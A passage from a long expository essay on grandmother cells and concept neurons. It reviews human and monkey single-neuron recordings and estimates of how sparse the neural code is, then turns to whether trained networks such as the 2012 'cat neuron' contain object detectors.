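In rats and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. If human neurons did the same, a cell that seemed to stand for Jennifer Aniston might stand for her only in one setting. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested this with 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients.

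For each session, the researchers chose two people, or occasionally two places, that had earlier produced responses in different units. They wrote two short stories about each, every one with a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator is at the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who admires the narrator's colourful shirt. Patients learned all four stories and retold each one when they saw the picture that stood for its time. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

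While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more strongly to one of the two identities. Only one of the 33 also responded differently depending on the story, and none of the other 704 units did, so there was no sign of cells that respond to a person only in one setting. A typical neuron in the hippocampus fired about 5 times a second at rest and 25 times a second when the Argentinian television host Diego Topa appeared, whichever story he was in. It didn't respond to Jackie Chan.

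The results were similar when the patients retold the stories. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 units for this part. Sixteen of them still distinguished between the identities, and none distinguished between the stories. Firing rose before the patient spoke the name.

Finding no difference can mean that the data are too noisy to show one, so Rey and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether two responses are the same to within a chosen margin. At least 95% of the cases passed. They also trained a program to guess, from the firing of all the units in a session, which person was on the screen and which story the patient was learning. It identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, and chance was 50% for both. The researchers had picked people that at least one of the units responded to, so the 84% doesn't mean that a few dozen neurons (the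 average session had 35 units) could identify anyone the patient knows.

Other researchers have reported "index" neurons in the human hippocampus, which fire when someone forms a memory of a particular episode and again when they recall it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt this interpretation because the comparison used a single trial, the patients may have thought of the same person or thing both times, and the studies did not test two memories involving the same person. Rey and colleagues did test such memories. Their result is strong for simple stories that patients rehearsed many times, but memories of real events in patients' lives might work differently.

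The story result suggests that concept cells represent a person more than a scene. It also means that their firing can be used to tell who is involved but not what that person is doing, which limits what the cells could contribute to thought.

### Pictures, names and sleep

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed such neurons through the night. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. In the morning, patients saw 100 to 150 pictures. The researchers chose up to 12 that produced responses and turned them into an illustrated story. In the evening, they tested the chosen pictures again, along with their written names, and then the patients learned the story.

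Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, the researchers set aside the 25 that responded to more than one. The remaining 314 responded to exactly one picture, but this appears to mean one out of just the 6 to 12 pictures in the story. Of these 314 units, 86 also responded to the written name, and only these count as concept cells in the study. The other 228 may have responded to something about how the picture looked.

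One unit responded to the picture and name of "Professor Elger", presumably the epilepsy specialist who co-wrote the paper. A patient on the ward would have known his face well, so this response was very likely learned rather than inborn. But the units already responded to their pictures and names before the patients saw the story, so learning the story did not create these responses.

When the patients recalled the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before the picture came back on the screen. There was nothing to see then, so the activity must have come from the patients' memory. This matters for whether these cells represent anything, because some philosophers think a true representation must be able to occur without its usual cause.

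The cells that responded to the story's contents became active again during slow-wave sleep, a deep stage that researchers associate with storing memories. They tended to fire together, especially during ripples, short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. The delays between the cells' firing were suitable for changing the strength of their connections, but the cells did not fire in the order of the story.

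In rats, by contrast, the hippocampus has place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and during sleep they can fire in the order of a route the rat has taken. Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the cells already stand for something. When a rat explores somewhere new, its place cells can take on locations in an order that fits a firing sequence they had before. Human concept cells have their meanings before the story begins, so there is no reason to expect an existing firing sequence to match the plot. Yet the patients recalled 94% of the items correctly the next morning, so they must have stored the order somehow, apparently not through the order in which these cells fired during sleep.

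### Regions of a visual map

Another group of researchers thinks that many neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to how things look. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025), Cao, Brunner and colleagues recorded 3,173 neurons over four experiments. The first used 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories. The analysis had several steps:

1. They gave the photographs to an artificial network trained to recognise objects, and used the activations in one of its late layers as a description of each photograph's appearance.
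2. They compressed these descriptions into a two-dimensional map, on which photographs that look alike lie close together.
3. For each neuron, they placed its firing rate for each photograph at that photograph's position and smoothed the result into a landscape of hills and valleys.
4. They shuffled the firing rates among the photographs 1,000 times, and looked for areas where the real landscape was higher than the shuffled ones.

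The researchers say that a neuron with such an area uses a region code. In the first experiment, 89 of 874 neurons did. The average region contained about 22 photographs from five or six categories. The researchers also found 82 neurons that responded to more than one category, and for 45 of them the categories were neighbours on the map. A neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of categories could therefore be responding to one range of appearances.

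In a few cases, a photograph's appearance did not match its official category. One photograph labeled "apple" showed an indoor scene with pictures of apples, and the map placed it among indoor scenes with chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron responded to visual features. But a neuron for the concept of a room would also have responded, because the photograph showed an indoor scene.

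A map from an artificial network may reveal little about the brain, so Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, built one from electrical signals in patients' visual cortex. One dimension ran from natural to artificial objects, and the other reflected whether things were animate. Of 928 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, 106 responded to a region of this map. A typical region contained 20 to 30 photographs from 10 to 15 categories, or about two of the ten photographs in each category. The photographs included cats, and a neuron of this kind might respond to a couple of them and to a few other animals that look similar, so it would not be a cat cell.

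### How strong is the evidence for a region code?

The best evidence comes from a companion study of faces, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Patients saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Of 1,577 neurons, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 53 to one person and 102 to several. Of those 102, 42 responded selectively only to people in one region of a map of facial appearance.

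People who look alike may also be connected in other ways, so the researchers asked patients to rate every pair of celebrities for visual similarity and for association. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Among 62 neurons, visual similarity alone explained which people the neuron responded to in 16 cases, association alone in 6, both in 21 and neither in 19.

They then tried faces that the patients had never seen. Twenty-six neurons had a region that contained some of these faces, and on average these neurons fired slightly more for strangers inside the region than for strangers outside it. In a further experiment with computer-generated faces, which the patients couldn't have remembered, 61 of 658 neurons had a region.

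Arruda and Quian Quiroga replied to the face study in May 2026. They objected that many of the responses could be false positives, because patients had seen each photograph only once and the threshold for a response was low, at two standard deviations. They also thought the regions looked arbitrary, with weak responses to many faces inside them and strong responses to many outside. They argued that a delay of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual perception and suggests memory.

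They have a point about false positives. Cao and colleagues used ten photographs of each person, which makes up for some of the noise in single showings. But 5% of neurons, or about 79 of the 1,577, would pass the first test by chance, and 155 passed both tests. The second test required the average response to some person to be two standard deviations above the mean for all 50. With 50 people, the highest average will often be that high by chance. The object studies have a similar problem. At a 5% chance level, we would expect about 44 of the 874 neurons and 46 of the 928 to have a region by chance, and 89 and 106 did. Those counts are much too high to be due to chance alone, but nearly half of the neurons counted could be false positives.

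The argument about timing is weaker. The 438-millisecond delay applies to the neurons that responded to a single person, the study's best candidates for concept cells. Neurons that responded to people who look alike took 264 milliseconds, and those that responded to associated people took 387. Still, the visual cortex began to respond after about 140 milliseconds in the 2026 study, so even the 264-millisecond responses came late enough for memory to contribute.

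Arruda and Quian Quiroga also say that associations between the faces, rather than their looks, could determine the responses. This is hard to reconcile with the responses to strangers and computer-generated faces, unless each of them reminded the patient of someone familiar. But a region of facial appearance cannot explain why a neuron responds to the letters of Halle Berry's name. Both kinds of neuron probably exist. Cao and colleagues agree, and suggest that neurons that respond to a region of facial appearance are an intermediate step between the visual cortex and neurons for particular people.

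### An experiment to tell them apart

To tell which of the two interpretations fits a given neuron, an experimenter would need pictures for which the interpretations predict different responses. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of one actress.

| What the patient sees | If the neuron responds to a range of appearances | If it responds to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who looks like her | Response | No response |
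| A co-star who looks different | No response | Perhaps a response |
| Her written name | No response | Response |
| The same photograph, after the patient learns that it shows someone else | No change | Weaker response or none |

The experimenter would have to show each item many times and set a strict threshold for what counts as a response, as in the concept-cell studies. The stranger who looks like the actress is the least decisive case, because a good likeness could make the patient think of her. Asking the patient and checking whether the response comes late would help show whether this happened.

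The last row is the best test because the picture stays the same and only the patient's belief changes. In the Sydney Opera House case, the researchers could have run this test by telling the patient that one of the buildings was a temple and showing all the pictures again. If the response to the temple had disappeared, the multi-unit's activity must have depended on the patient's belief. If the response had stayed as strong and as fast as before, shape would be the more likely explanation.

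### Faces as points in a space

Recordings from monkeys led to a different account, in which single cells don't stand for individual faces. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) note in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that graded responses are common in the neocortex, particularly its visual areas. In 2017, Chang and Tsao showed how such responses could identify a face. They recorded from about 200 cells in face areas of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex and described each face by 50 numbers, making it a point in a 50-dimensional space.

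In their model, each cell has a preferred direction, or axis, in this space. If x is the list of numbers that describes the face and a is the list that describes the cell's axis, the firing rate is

r = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

where b is a constant. The cell fires more the further a face lies along its axis, and it ignores differences in any direction at right angles to the axis.

Suppose faces vary along two dimensions instead of 50, and that one cell has the axis (0.6, 0.8) and another has the axis (0.8, −0.6). Face P lies at (10, 0) and face Q at (2, 6). Relative to baseline, the first cell's response to P is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 6, and its response to Q is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. It can't distinguish the two faces, though they are quite different. The second cell's responses, also relative to baseline, are 8 to P and −2 to Q. From both cells' responses, we can work out exactly where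 any face lies. With 50 dimensions we need at least 50 cells with different axes, and more if the responses are noisy. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few hundred neurons are enough to reconstruct realistic faces in detail.

An axis cell could easily be mistaken for a grandmother cell. If an experimenter shows it a hundred faces and one lies much further along the axis than the rest, the cell will seem to respond selectively to that person. But many other faces would produce exactly the same response, and a face still further along would produce a larger one. The response of a cell with a region code instead falls off on every side of the region. In the object study by Cao and colleagues, only 3.2% of the human neurons fitted an axis code, fewer than expected by chance.

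Bowers's objection about unfamiliar stimuli applies to such experiments. A monkey could use an axis code for strangers' faces and still have dedicated cells for the animals it lives with, so testing for such cells requires familiar faces.

### Faces that the monkey knows

Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*, recorded from a small area near the front of the temporal lobe in two monkeys and, for comparison, from AM, a face area in the inferior temporal cortex. They showed the two monkeys 205 pictures, including 12 of monkeys they knew personally and 72 of unfamiliar monkeys.

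The 98 cells in the temporal pole responded on average more than three times as strongly to familiar monkeys as to unfamiliar ones. The 130 cells in AM showed no such preference. The monkeys had seen every picture thousands of times, so the difference came from meeting the other animals in real life. The temporal pole cells also seemed to respond to the face as a whole. The inner part of a face produced nearly the full response, but the eyes, nose and mouth on their own produced very little, and these small responses did not add up to the full response.

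One cell responded to only one of the 145 faces, that of a familiar monkey, which is about as close to a grandmother cell as anything in the monkey recordings. Others responded to several familiar monkeys. Landi and colleagues concluded that the population, rather than any single cell, represents an individual. Their evidence was that the cells ranged from narrowly to broadly tuned, and that a program could distinguish the familiar monkeys using the combined activity of all the cells. But the program's success doesn't rule out cells dedicated to individuals, because it would also succeed if some of the cells were. The one very selective cell doesn't prove much either, since the set contained only a dozen familiar monkeys.

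She and colleagues recorded from the same two areas and from a third, in the perirhinal cortex, and came to different conclusions. In all three, the strength of the response differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces, but which kind produced the stronger response depended on how often each kind appeared in the experiment. That could matter for Landi and colleagues' result, because their set contained six times as many unfamiliar monkeys as familiar ones. She and colleagues also replotted Landi and colleagues' data and found that a small fraction of the cells dominated the average preference for familiar monkeys.

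This last finding is a reason to distrust the average, but it is not evidence against grandmother cells. If a few cells were dedicated to the familiar monkeys and the rest did something else, those few would dominate the average in the same way. To test for grandmother cells, one would need to know whether each of the dominant cells responds to one individual across many photographs and to no other familiar animal.

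She and colleagues' main result is that cells in AM and the perirhinal cortex at first used the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces, but later in the response the axis for familiar faces turned to a different direction. In the two-dimensional example, the first cell's axis would change from (0.6, 0.8) to another direction, but only for faces that the monkey knew. The same cells could therefore carry information about what the face looks like and, a moment later, about the memory of it. In the temporal pole this change was much weaker.

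This test used familiar faces and found a distributed code in two of the areas where dedicated cells might have been, which removes the objection that nobody had looked at familiar faces there. A defender of grandmother cells could still argue that they are further along, in the hippocampus, where the human concept cells are. But some cells there respond to two co-stars, which is evidence against a cell dedicated to one person.

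A more recent study from Tsao's laboratory makes it even harder to say what one of these cells represents. According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex switch within about 20 milliseconds from a code suited to detecting faces to one suited to telling them apart. Most studies of selectivity count impulses over several hundred milliseconds, which would combine responses from both codes.

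## How many neurons does the brain use for one concept?

Nobody can count all the neurons that respond to a cat. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons and a typical adult recognises tens of thousands of things, but a recording session covers a few dozen neurons and about a hundred pictures. Researchers therefore estimate the sparseness of the code, a, which is the average fraction of things that a neuron responds to. This is also the average fraction of neurons that respond to a thing. If each neuron responded to just one thing, a would be 1 divided by the number of things the person knows. In the densest codes, a is about a half.

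### Why a code might be sparse

A group of 100 units, each either on or off, can form 100 patterns if exactly one unit is active at a time. If exactly five are active, the group can form (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / 120 = 75,287,520 patterns. If any number may be active, it can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

A code that uses every possible pattern can represent the most concepts, but it isn't the best code because some patterns differ in only one unit. A single misfiring unit would then change the pattern for "cat" into the pattern for something else. A code could use only some of the dense patterns, but these would still overlap a lot. In a population of 100 units, two random patterns with 50 active units share 25 of them on average, whereas two with five active units share 0.25.

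Overlap causes trouble when a network learns. A network stores what it has learned in its connections, so if a unit is active for both cats and dogs, changing its connections to learn something about cats also changes the network's response to dogs. But overlap can also help. Plaut and McClelland say that networks tend to learn denser codes when similar inputs need similar outputs, because what they learn about one case carries over to the next. When similar inputs need different outputs, as in recognising faces or words, networks learn sparser codes.

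Sparse patterns are also easy for the next stage to read. Suppose "cat" activates five particular units, each connected to a reader unit with strength 1. If the reader's threshold is 3.5, it becomes active even when one of the five fails to activate. Of the 75 million other patterns, only 475 contain four of the five units and would activate the reader by mistake.

Energy also matters, because impulses use a lot of it. Picking out one of n equally likely patterns takes log₂ n bits of information. A group of 100 neurons can therefore carry 6.6 bits with one neuron active, 26.2 with five, and 100 when any number may be active, which means 50 on average. That is 6.6, 5.2 and 2 bits per active neuron, so one active neuron is best if only active neurons are counted. Resting neurons use energy too, however. If each uses a twentieth as much as an active one, the three codes carry about 1.1, 2.7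 and 1.9 bits for the energy that one active neuron uses, and five active neurons are best. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, cite more realistic calculations that put the optimum at a few per cent of neurons active.

### What a sparse code learns from photographs

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field built a model that learned a sparse code for small patches of natural photographs. The model describes a patch as a sum of picture elements, each multiplied by an activity. If I(x) is the brightness of pixel x, φᵢ(x) is the value of element i at that pixel and aᵢ is the element's activity, the model minimises

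E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the patch and the model's version of it. The second is a penalty on activity, where S can be, for example, the absolute value of aᵢ. A larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. The elements must keep a fixed length, because otherwise making them larger and their activities smaller would reduce the penalty.

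Suppose a patch is a bright line of four pixels, each with brightness 2. Four single-pixel elements can reproduce it with an activity of 2 each, for a total penalty of 8λ. One element with the value ½ at each of the four pixels can reproduce it with an activity of 4, for a penalty of 4λ. If such lines are common in the photographs, the model does better with an element for lines. The model learns by repeating two steps over many patches. It finds the best activities for the current elements, then adjusts the elements slightly to reduce E.

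The elements turned into short edges, each with its own position and angle. They resembled the preferred stimuli of cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that respond to lines. *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* stresses that this happened without supervision. Nobody told the model what the photographs showed or that it should look for edges. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in language models, minimise a similar sum.)

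This is good evidence that sparseness can explain edge cells, but recognizing a cat is much more complex than detecting an edge. Even for V1, the evidence is mixed. If the visual cortex learned to be as sparse as possible, its activity should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, recorded from ferrets of different ages watching natural films and found that activity became less sparse with experience.

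### Could the next layer be made of grandmother cells?

The gap between 100 patterns and 2¹⁰⁰ is a standard argument against grandmother cells because it seems to show that dedicated units waste capacity. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin reply that this argument applies only to a layer that must represent any possible input. A memory only has to recognise what it has stored, and its connections limit how much it can store. By that measure, they argue, dedicated cells can be fully efficient.

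A model that Baum, Moody and Wilczek published in 1988 has 1,000 input units, and each person activates 50 of them. To store a person, the model connects an unused memory unit to those 50. An unrelated person activates 2.5 of the 50 on average, while a quarter of the stored person's features activate 12 or 13. A threshold of 8 therefore lets the memory unit respond to a partial description of the person, and its output connections then fill in the missing features. New memories hardly disturb old ones, because each has its own unit. The memory units are grandmother cells, but they depend on a distributed code in the input layer.

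A model by Hopfield does the same job without dedicated units. It also has 1,000 units with 50 active per person, but it stores memories of people in the connections among those units, and each unit takes part in many memories. Collins and Jin point out that if an experimenter tested fewer than about 10 or 20 people, many units would respond to only one person, and the experimenter could easily mistake those units for grandmother cells.

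### One neuron and a hundred pictures

Suppose a neuron responds to exactly one of 100 pictures, each of a different thing. Let a be its sparseness, the probability that it responds to any given picture. The probability of this result is then 100a(1 − a)⁹⁹. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate a from such results, starting from a flat prior, which treats every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For this neuron, that gives a distribution proportional to a(1 − a)⁹⁹, known as Beta(2, 100). Its mean is 2/102, or about 2%, and a has a 95% probability of being below about 4.6%.

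If the person knows 20,000 things, 2% is 400 of them and 4.6% is more than 900. But a grandmother cell would have given the same result if the one thing it responds to happened to be among the pictures, so this result doesn't distinguish a grandmother cell from a cell that responds to hundreds of things.

Finding a neuron that responds to exactly one of 100 pictures does little to show whether it is a grandmother cell. If a cell is dedicated to one of 20,000 things, there is only a 0.5% chance that the pictures include that thing, whereas a neuron with a sparseness of 1% has a 37% chance of responding to exactly one picture. For a neuron picked at random, that would be strong evidence against a grandmother cell, but the famous neurons became famous because they responded. A dedicated cell that responds at all always responds to exactly one picture, and a neuron with a sparseness of 1% that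 responds at all does so 58% of the time. That difference is too small to settle the question, so to learn more, researchers also have to count the neurons that didn't respond.

### From 1,425 units to five million neurons

In the study that found the Jennifer Aniston neuron, the units that responded to at least one picture responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. The average falls to 0.37% across all 993 units, including those that responded to none.

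Waydo and colleagues made a more careful estimate, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions in 11 patients. For each session, they counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that produced at least one response. They calculated the probability of each value of a given these two counts, then averaged the distributions across sessions. When a response had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations, the mean estimate was 0.54%, and a was below 1.4% with 95% probability. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the mean was 1.2%. They concluded that a most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

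At 0.54%, about 5 million of the billion neurons respond to a typical object. Waydo and colleagues used an older estimate that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, which implies that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of them.

Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 stimuli might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that this misreads the estimate, because *a* is the fraction of distinct things that a neuron responds to. If each neuron responded to only one thing and *a* were 0.2% or more, the person could know at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few.

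They are right about what the estimate means, but their limit of 500 is less secure. It treats 0.2% as the lowest possible value of a, whereas Waydo and colleagues said their result should be read as an upper bound. One reason is that Waydo's team showed pictures of celebrities, landmarks and relatives, which probably produce more responses than less familiar things would.

The other reason is that electrodes miss many cells. In the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. The rest produce no detectable impulses. If they belong to the same system and would fire when shown the right picture, the true a is much lower.

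The estimate could also be too low, because some of the recorded neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive neurons, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. Alternatively, the neurons may signal that something is recent or familiar. Each might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking, though a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

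### Most of the cells are almost silent

Waydo and colleagues assumed that all neurons have the same sparseness, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. With a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical session should have had 15.9 responsive units. The actual average was 7.9, though the number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9). The researchers judged the overall agreement to be very good, but the shortage of responsive units suggests that a few neurons respond often and most respond rarely.

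Magyar and Collins tested this on later data from the same group of experimenters, including 1,194 units in the hippocampus. Patients saw about 97 pictures. The table shows how many units responded to a given number of pictures, next to the counts expected from Magyar and Collins's fitted values.

| Pictures that the unit responded to | Units observed | Expected with one sparseness for all | Expected with two groups |
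|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | fewer than 1 | 18 |

If every unit is assumed to respond to the same share of pictures, the best-fitting value is 0.26%, but this predicts too few units that never respond and almost none that respond to three or more pictures. A model with two groups fits well, with 6% of the units responding to 2.6% of pictures and the other 94% responding to 0.1%. Most of the units that responded to exactly one picture belong to the second group. The model also fits the data from the entorhinal cortex, but it is less reliable for the amygdala and fits the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

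Many recorded units combine signals from two or more neurons, which makes the code look denser than it is. After a rough correction for this, 96% of hippocampal neurons each respond to 0.06% of pictures, and the other 4% each respond to 2.4%. If the whole medial temporal lobe worked this way, a typical picture would activate about 1.5 million neurons. More than half of those would belong to the less selective 4%, so this small group could produce most of the activity at any moment, even though most neurons in the region are very selective.

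The two groups may be the same type of cell. Magyar and Collins suggest that a neuron that hardly ever responds to celebrities might often respond to something else, such as tunes.

### Is that sparse enough for grandmother cells?

With 10,000 to 30,000 things, a sparseness of 0.06% means that each neuron in the larger group responds to between 6 and 18 of them. Magyar and Collins think a person stores far more than that, perhaps a million concepts if memories of particular events count. They relate the numbers as follows:

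sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total number of concepts

With a million concepts, the product in brackets is about 600. If each neuron had only one concept, a single picture would have to bring about 600 concepts to mind at once. A photograph of Jennifer Aniston might well call up several, such as her co-stars and scenes from *Friends*, but 600 seems too many. Magyar and Collins conclude that even their figure is much too high for a strictly local code.

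Simon Thorpe, who is sympathetic to grandmother cells, raises a similar difficulty in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, observing that experimenters seem to find such selective neurons too often. If each of the 1,194 units were dedicated to one of 20,000 things, showing 97 pictures should produce about six responses. But 113 units responded to exactly one picture.

Collins and Jin had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they allowed for the silent cells. They estimated that there may be 30 times as many cells near the electrodes as the experimenters reported. In that case, the 1,194 units stand for about 36,000 cells, and dedicated cells would produce about 170 responses, more than enough to explain the 113. They calculated from the 2005 data that the selective cells could code for 100,000 categories or more, enough for a grandmother-cell system.

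This shows that the counts are compatible with grandmother cells if a very large number of unrecorded cells behave in just the right way, which nobody has shown. Some silent cells may have another function, or may respond to many things in other circumstances. The counts also don't show whether the things that activate a cell are related. Collins and Jin suggest that cells like the one that responds to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow may be dedicated to a remembered episode involving both people, but then that neuron is not a cell for Jennifer Aniston.

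The silent cells also leave the number of neurons per concept very uncertain. Waydo and colleagues estimated 5 million, and the two-group model gives about 1.5 million. If there are 30 cells for every one detected, and the undetected ones hardly ever respond, the model's figure falls to about 50,000, which is still well above one.

### A denser code in monkeys

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, wrote that grandmother cells, localist codes and distributed codes seem to lie on one continuum, so it may be more sensible to measure how sparse a code is than to decide which label fits it. They also expected codes to vary across the brain, with distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser codes in higher areas.

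Edmund Rolls's recordings from monkeys do suggest a much denser code in the visual cortex. Rolls (2017), in *Cortical coding*, measures sparseness from firing rates, as

(mean rate)² / mean of the squared rates

where both means are over all the pictures. If a neuron fires at one fixed rate for some pictures and not at all for the rest, this equals the fraction of pictures it responds to. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, tested neurons that responded mainly to faces, using 23 faces and 45 other pictures. For 14 neurons, the average was 0.65, or 0.33 after subtracting the rate at which each neuron fires anyway. A neuron that responded to a single picture would have scored 1/68, or about 0.015. In the monkey hippocampus, Rolls found an average of 0.34 for neurons that respond to the place the animal is looking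 at.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the human ones. Magyar and Collins show that Rolls's measure can mostly reflect a neuron's weak responses. For example, a neuron might fire 40 times a second for one picture out of 100 and 5 times a second for the rest. It is clearly selective, and its sparseness is 0.01 by the threshold method but 0.70 by Rolls's formula. Subtracting the background rate of 5 lowers Rolls's score to 0.01, but only because the background is steady. If the neuron also fired 4 times a second above that background for 50 of the other pictures, the score after subtraction would be 0.27, although one picture would still stand out clearly.

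The figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Rolls notes that for every neuron included, at least ten others in the area responded to none of the 68 pictures, so the true figure is well below 0.33.

Still, measurement explains only part of the difference between the monkey and human results. A grandmother cell should have two typical firing rates, one near zero and a high one that it rarely reaches. But a few faces made a face neuron fire fast, more made it fire moderately, and many made it fire slowly. Rolls argues that such graded responses let the brain generalise between similar faces and cope with the loss of some neurons.

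Rolls also calculated how much information the neurons carried about which of 20 faces the monkey saw. Identifying the face takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. One neuron gave 0.34 bits on average, and the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of faces the neurons could distinguish therefore grew exponentially with the number of neurons, whereas Rolls argues that it would grow only in proportion if each face had its own cell.

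Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, tested that argument on a simulated network that was localist by design. Each of its 110 units was tuned to one of 110 pictures of faces, and the first unit to reach a set activation correctly identified the picture every time. Each unit also responded to other faces, but more weakly, depending on how similar they were to its own. Page then measured up to 14 units at a time, leaving out the unit tuned to the face on show. Information grew by 0.23 to 0.4 bits per unit, close to the monkey data, and the number of distinguishable faces grew exponentially. By Rolls's formula, the network's sparseness was 0.85, which would normally indicate a very distributed code.

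So neither the information curve nor the sparseness score can rule out a localist code. This also counts against Quian Quiroga and Kreiman's suggestion to replace the labels with a sparseness measure, because a network can have a unit for every face and still score as dense. But Page's units are localist only in the sense that each responds most strongly to its own face, which is far from the original idea of a grandmother cell.

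### Categories instead of individuals

Most of the human estimates come from pictures of particular people and places, whereas "cat" is a category. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports recordings from 721 neurons in the human hippocampus, made while people remembered pictures from five categories. A model was trained to identify the category from the neurons' firing. For any one category, it used all but about 19% to 28% of the neurons on average.

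Information about a category can be spread over most of the recorded neurons, even in a region where some cells respond to one person out of a hundred. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the hippocampus responds to each category. A model can use a neuron that fires only slightly more or slightly later for one category than for another, and such a neuron would never pass the five-standard-deviation threshold in the concept-cell studies.

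## Do trained networks contain cat detectors, and how would we know?

Researchers can read the activation of every unit in an artificial network for as many images as they like, so they don't have to extrapolate from a few dozen cells and a hundred pictures. They still have to decide what counts as a detector. There are many measures, and the same unit can look excellent by one and poor by another.

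### The cat neuron of 2012

The best-known candidate for a cat detector comes from Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford University. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), they asked whether a network could learn to detect faces and cats from unlabelled images. The conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons" inspired the work. They presented it at a conference in 2012.

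The training images were single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had about a billion adjustable connections and nine layers, which repeated the same three steps three times:

1. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum over a small patch of its input.
2. Each unit in the second layer combines the outputs of neighbouring units, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Small shifts in the picture then make little difference.
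3. The third layer adjusts each activation relative to those around it, which evens out differences in contrast.

Training took three days on 1,000 computers. It minimised a sum with no term concerning cats, much like Olshausen and Field's except that the penalty on activity applied to pooled groups of units.

The team looked for a cat unit only after training, and this search did need labels. They collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, chosen at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the accuracy of the best one. The best unit was right 74.8% of the time (74.6% in one of the paper's tables). Always answering "no" would have been right 64.8% of the time, the share of pictures without a cat.

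Luck explains little of this result. Searching through so many units could turn up a good score by chance, but the best unit in the same network before training reached only 66.0%. For faces, the best unit scored 81.7%. When the team removed every training image in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network, the best score fell to 72.5%. The unit had evidently learned from the faces in the videos, though nobody had labelled them. Le and colleagues suggested that a baby could, in principle, also learn to group faces just from seeing many of them.

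The result is much weaker as evidence for a grandmother cell. An accuracy of 74.8% means about 7,160 mistakes, compared with 10,000 for always answering "no". We also can't tell from the accuracy what kind of mistakes the unit makes. It would be about the same for a unit that fires for 28% of the cats and nothing else as for one that fires for 90% of the cats and a third of the other pictures. The paper gives no separate figure for foxes or other animals that look like cats. It reports that shifting, resizing and turning the picture made little difference to the face unit, but doesn't report this for the cat unit.

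The team also did not show that the network used the unit to recognise cats. To make the network recognise objects, they attached classifiers to the whole top layer and then adjusted the entire network with labelled images. So "cat neuron" seems too strong a name for a unit that responded more to cat faces than to most other things.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a cat, and a unit fires (its activation exceeds a chosen threshold) for 60% of cat images and 1% of all others. Out of a million images, 1,000 show cats, and the unit fires for 600 of them. It also fires for 9,990 of the 999,000 other images. Only 600 of its 10,590 firings, or about 6%, are for cat images.

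The unit's hit rate is 60%, its false-alarm rate is 1%, and its precision, the share of its firings that are responses to cats, is 6%. Only the precision depends on how common cats are. If half the images showed cats, it would be 98%.

Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 0.59 here. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often whether or not there is a cat.

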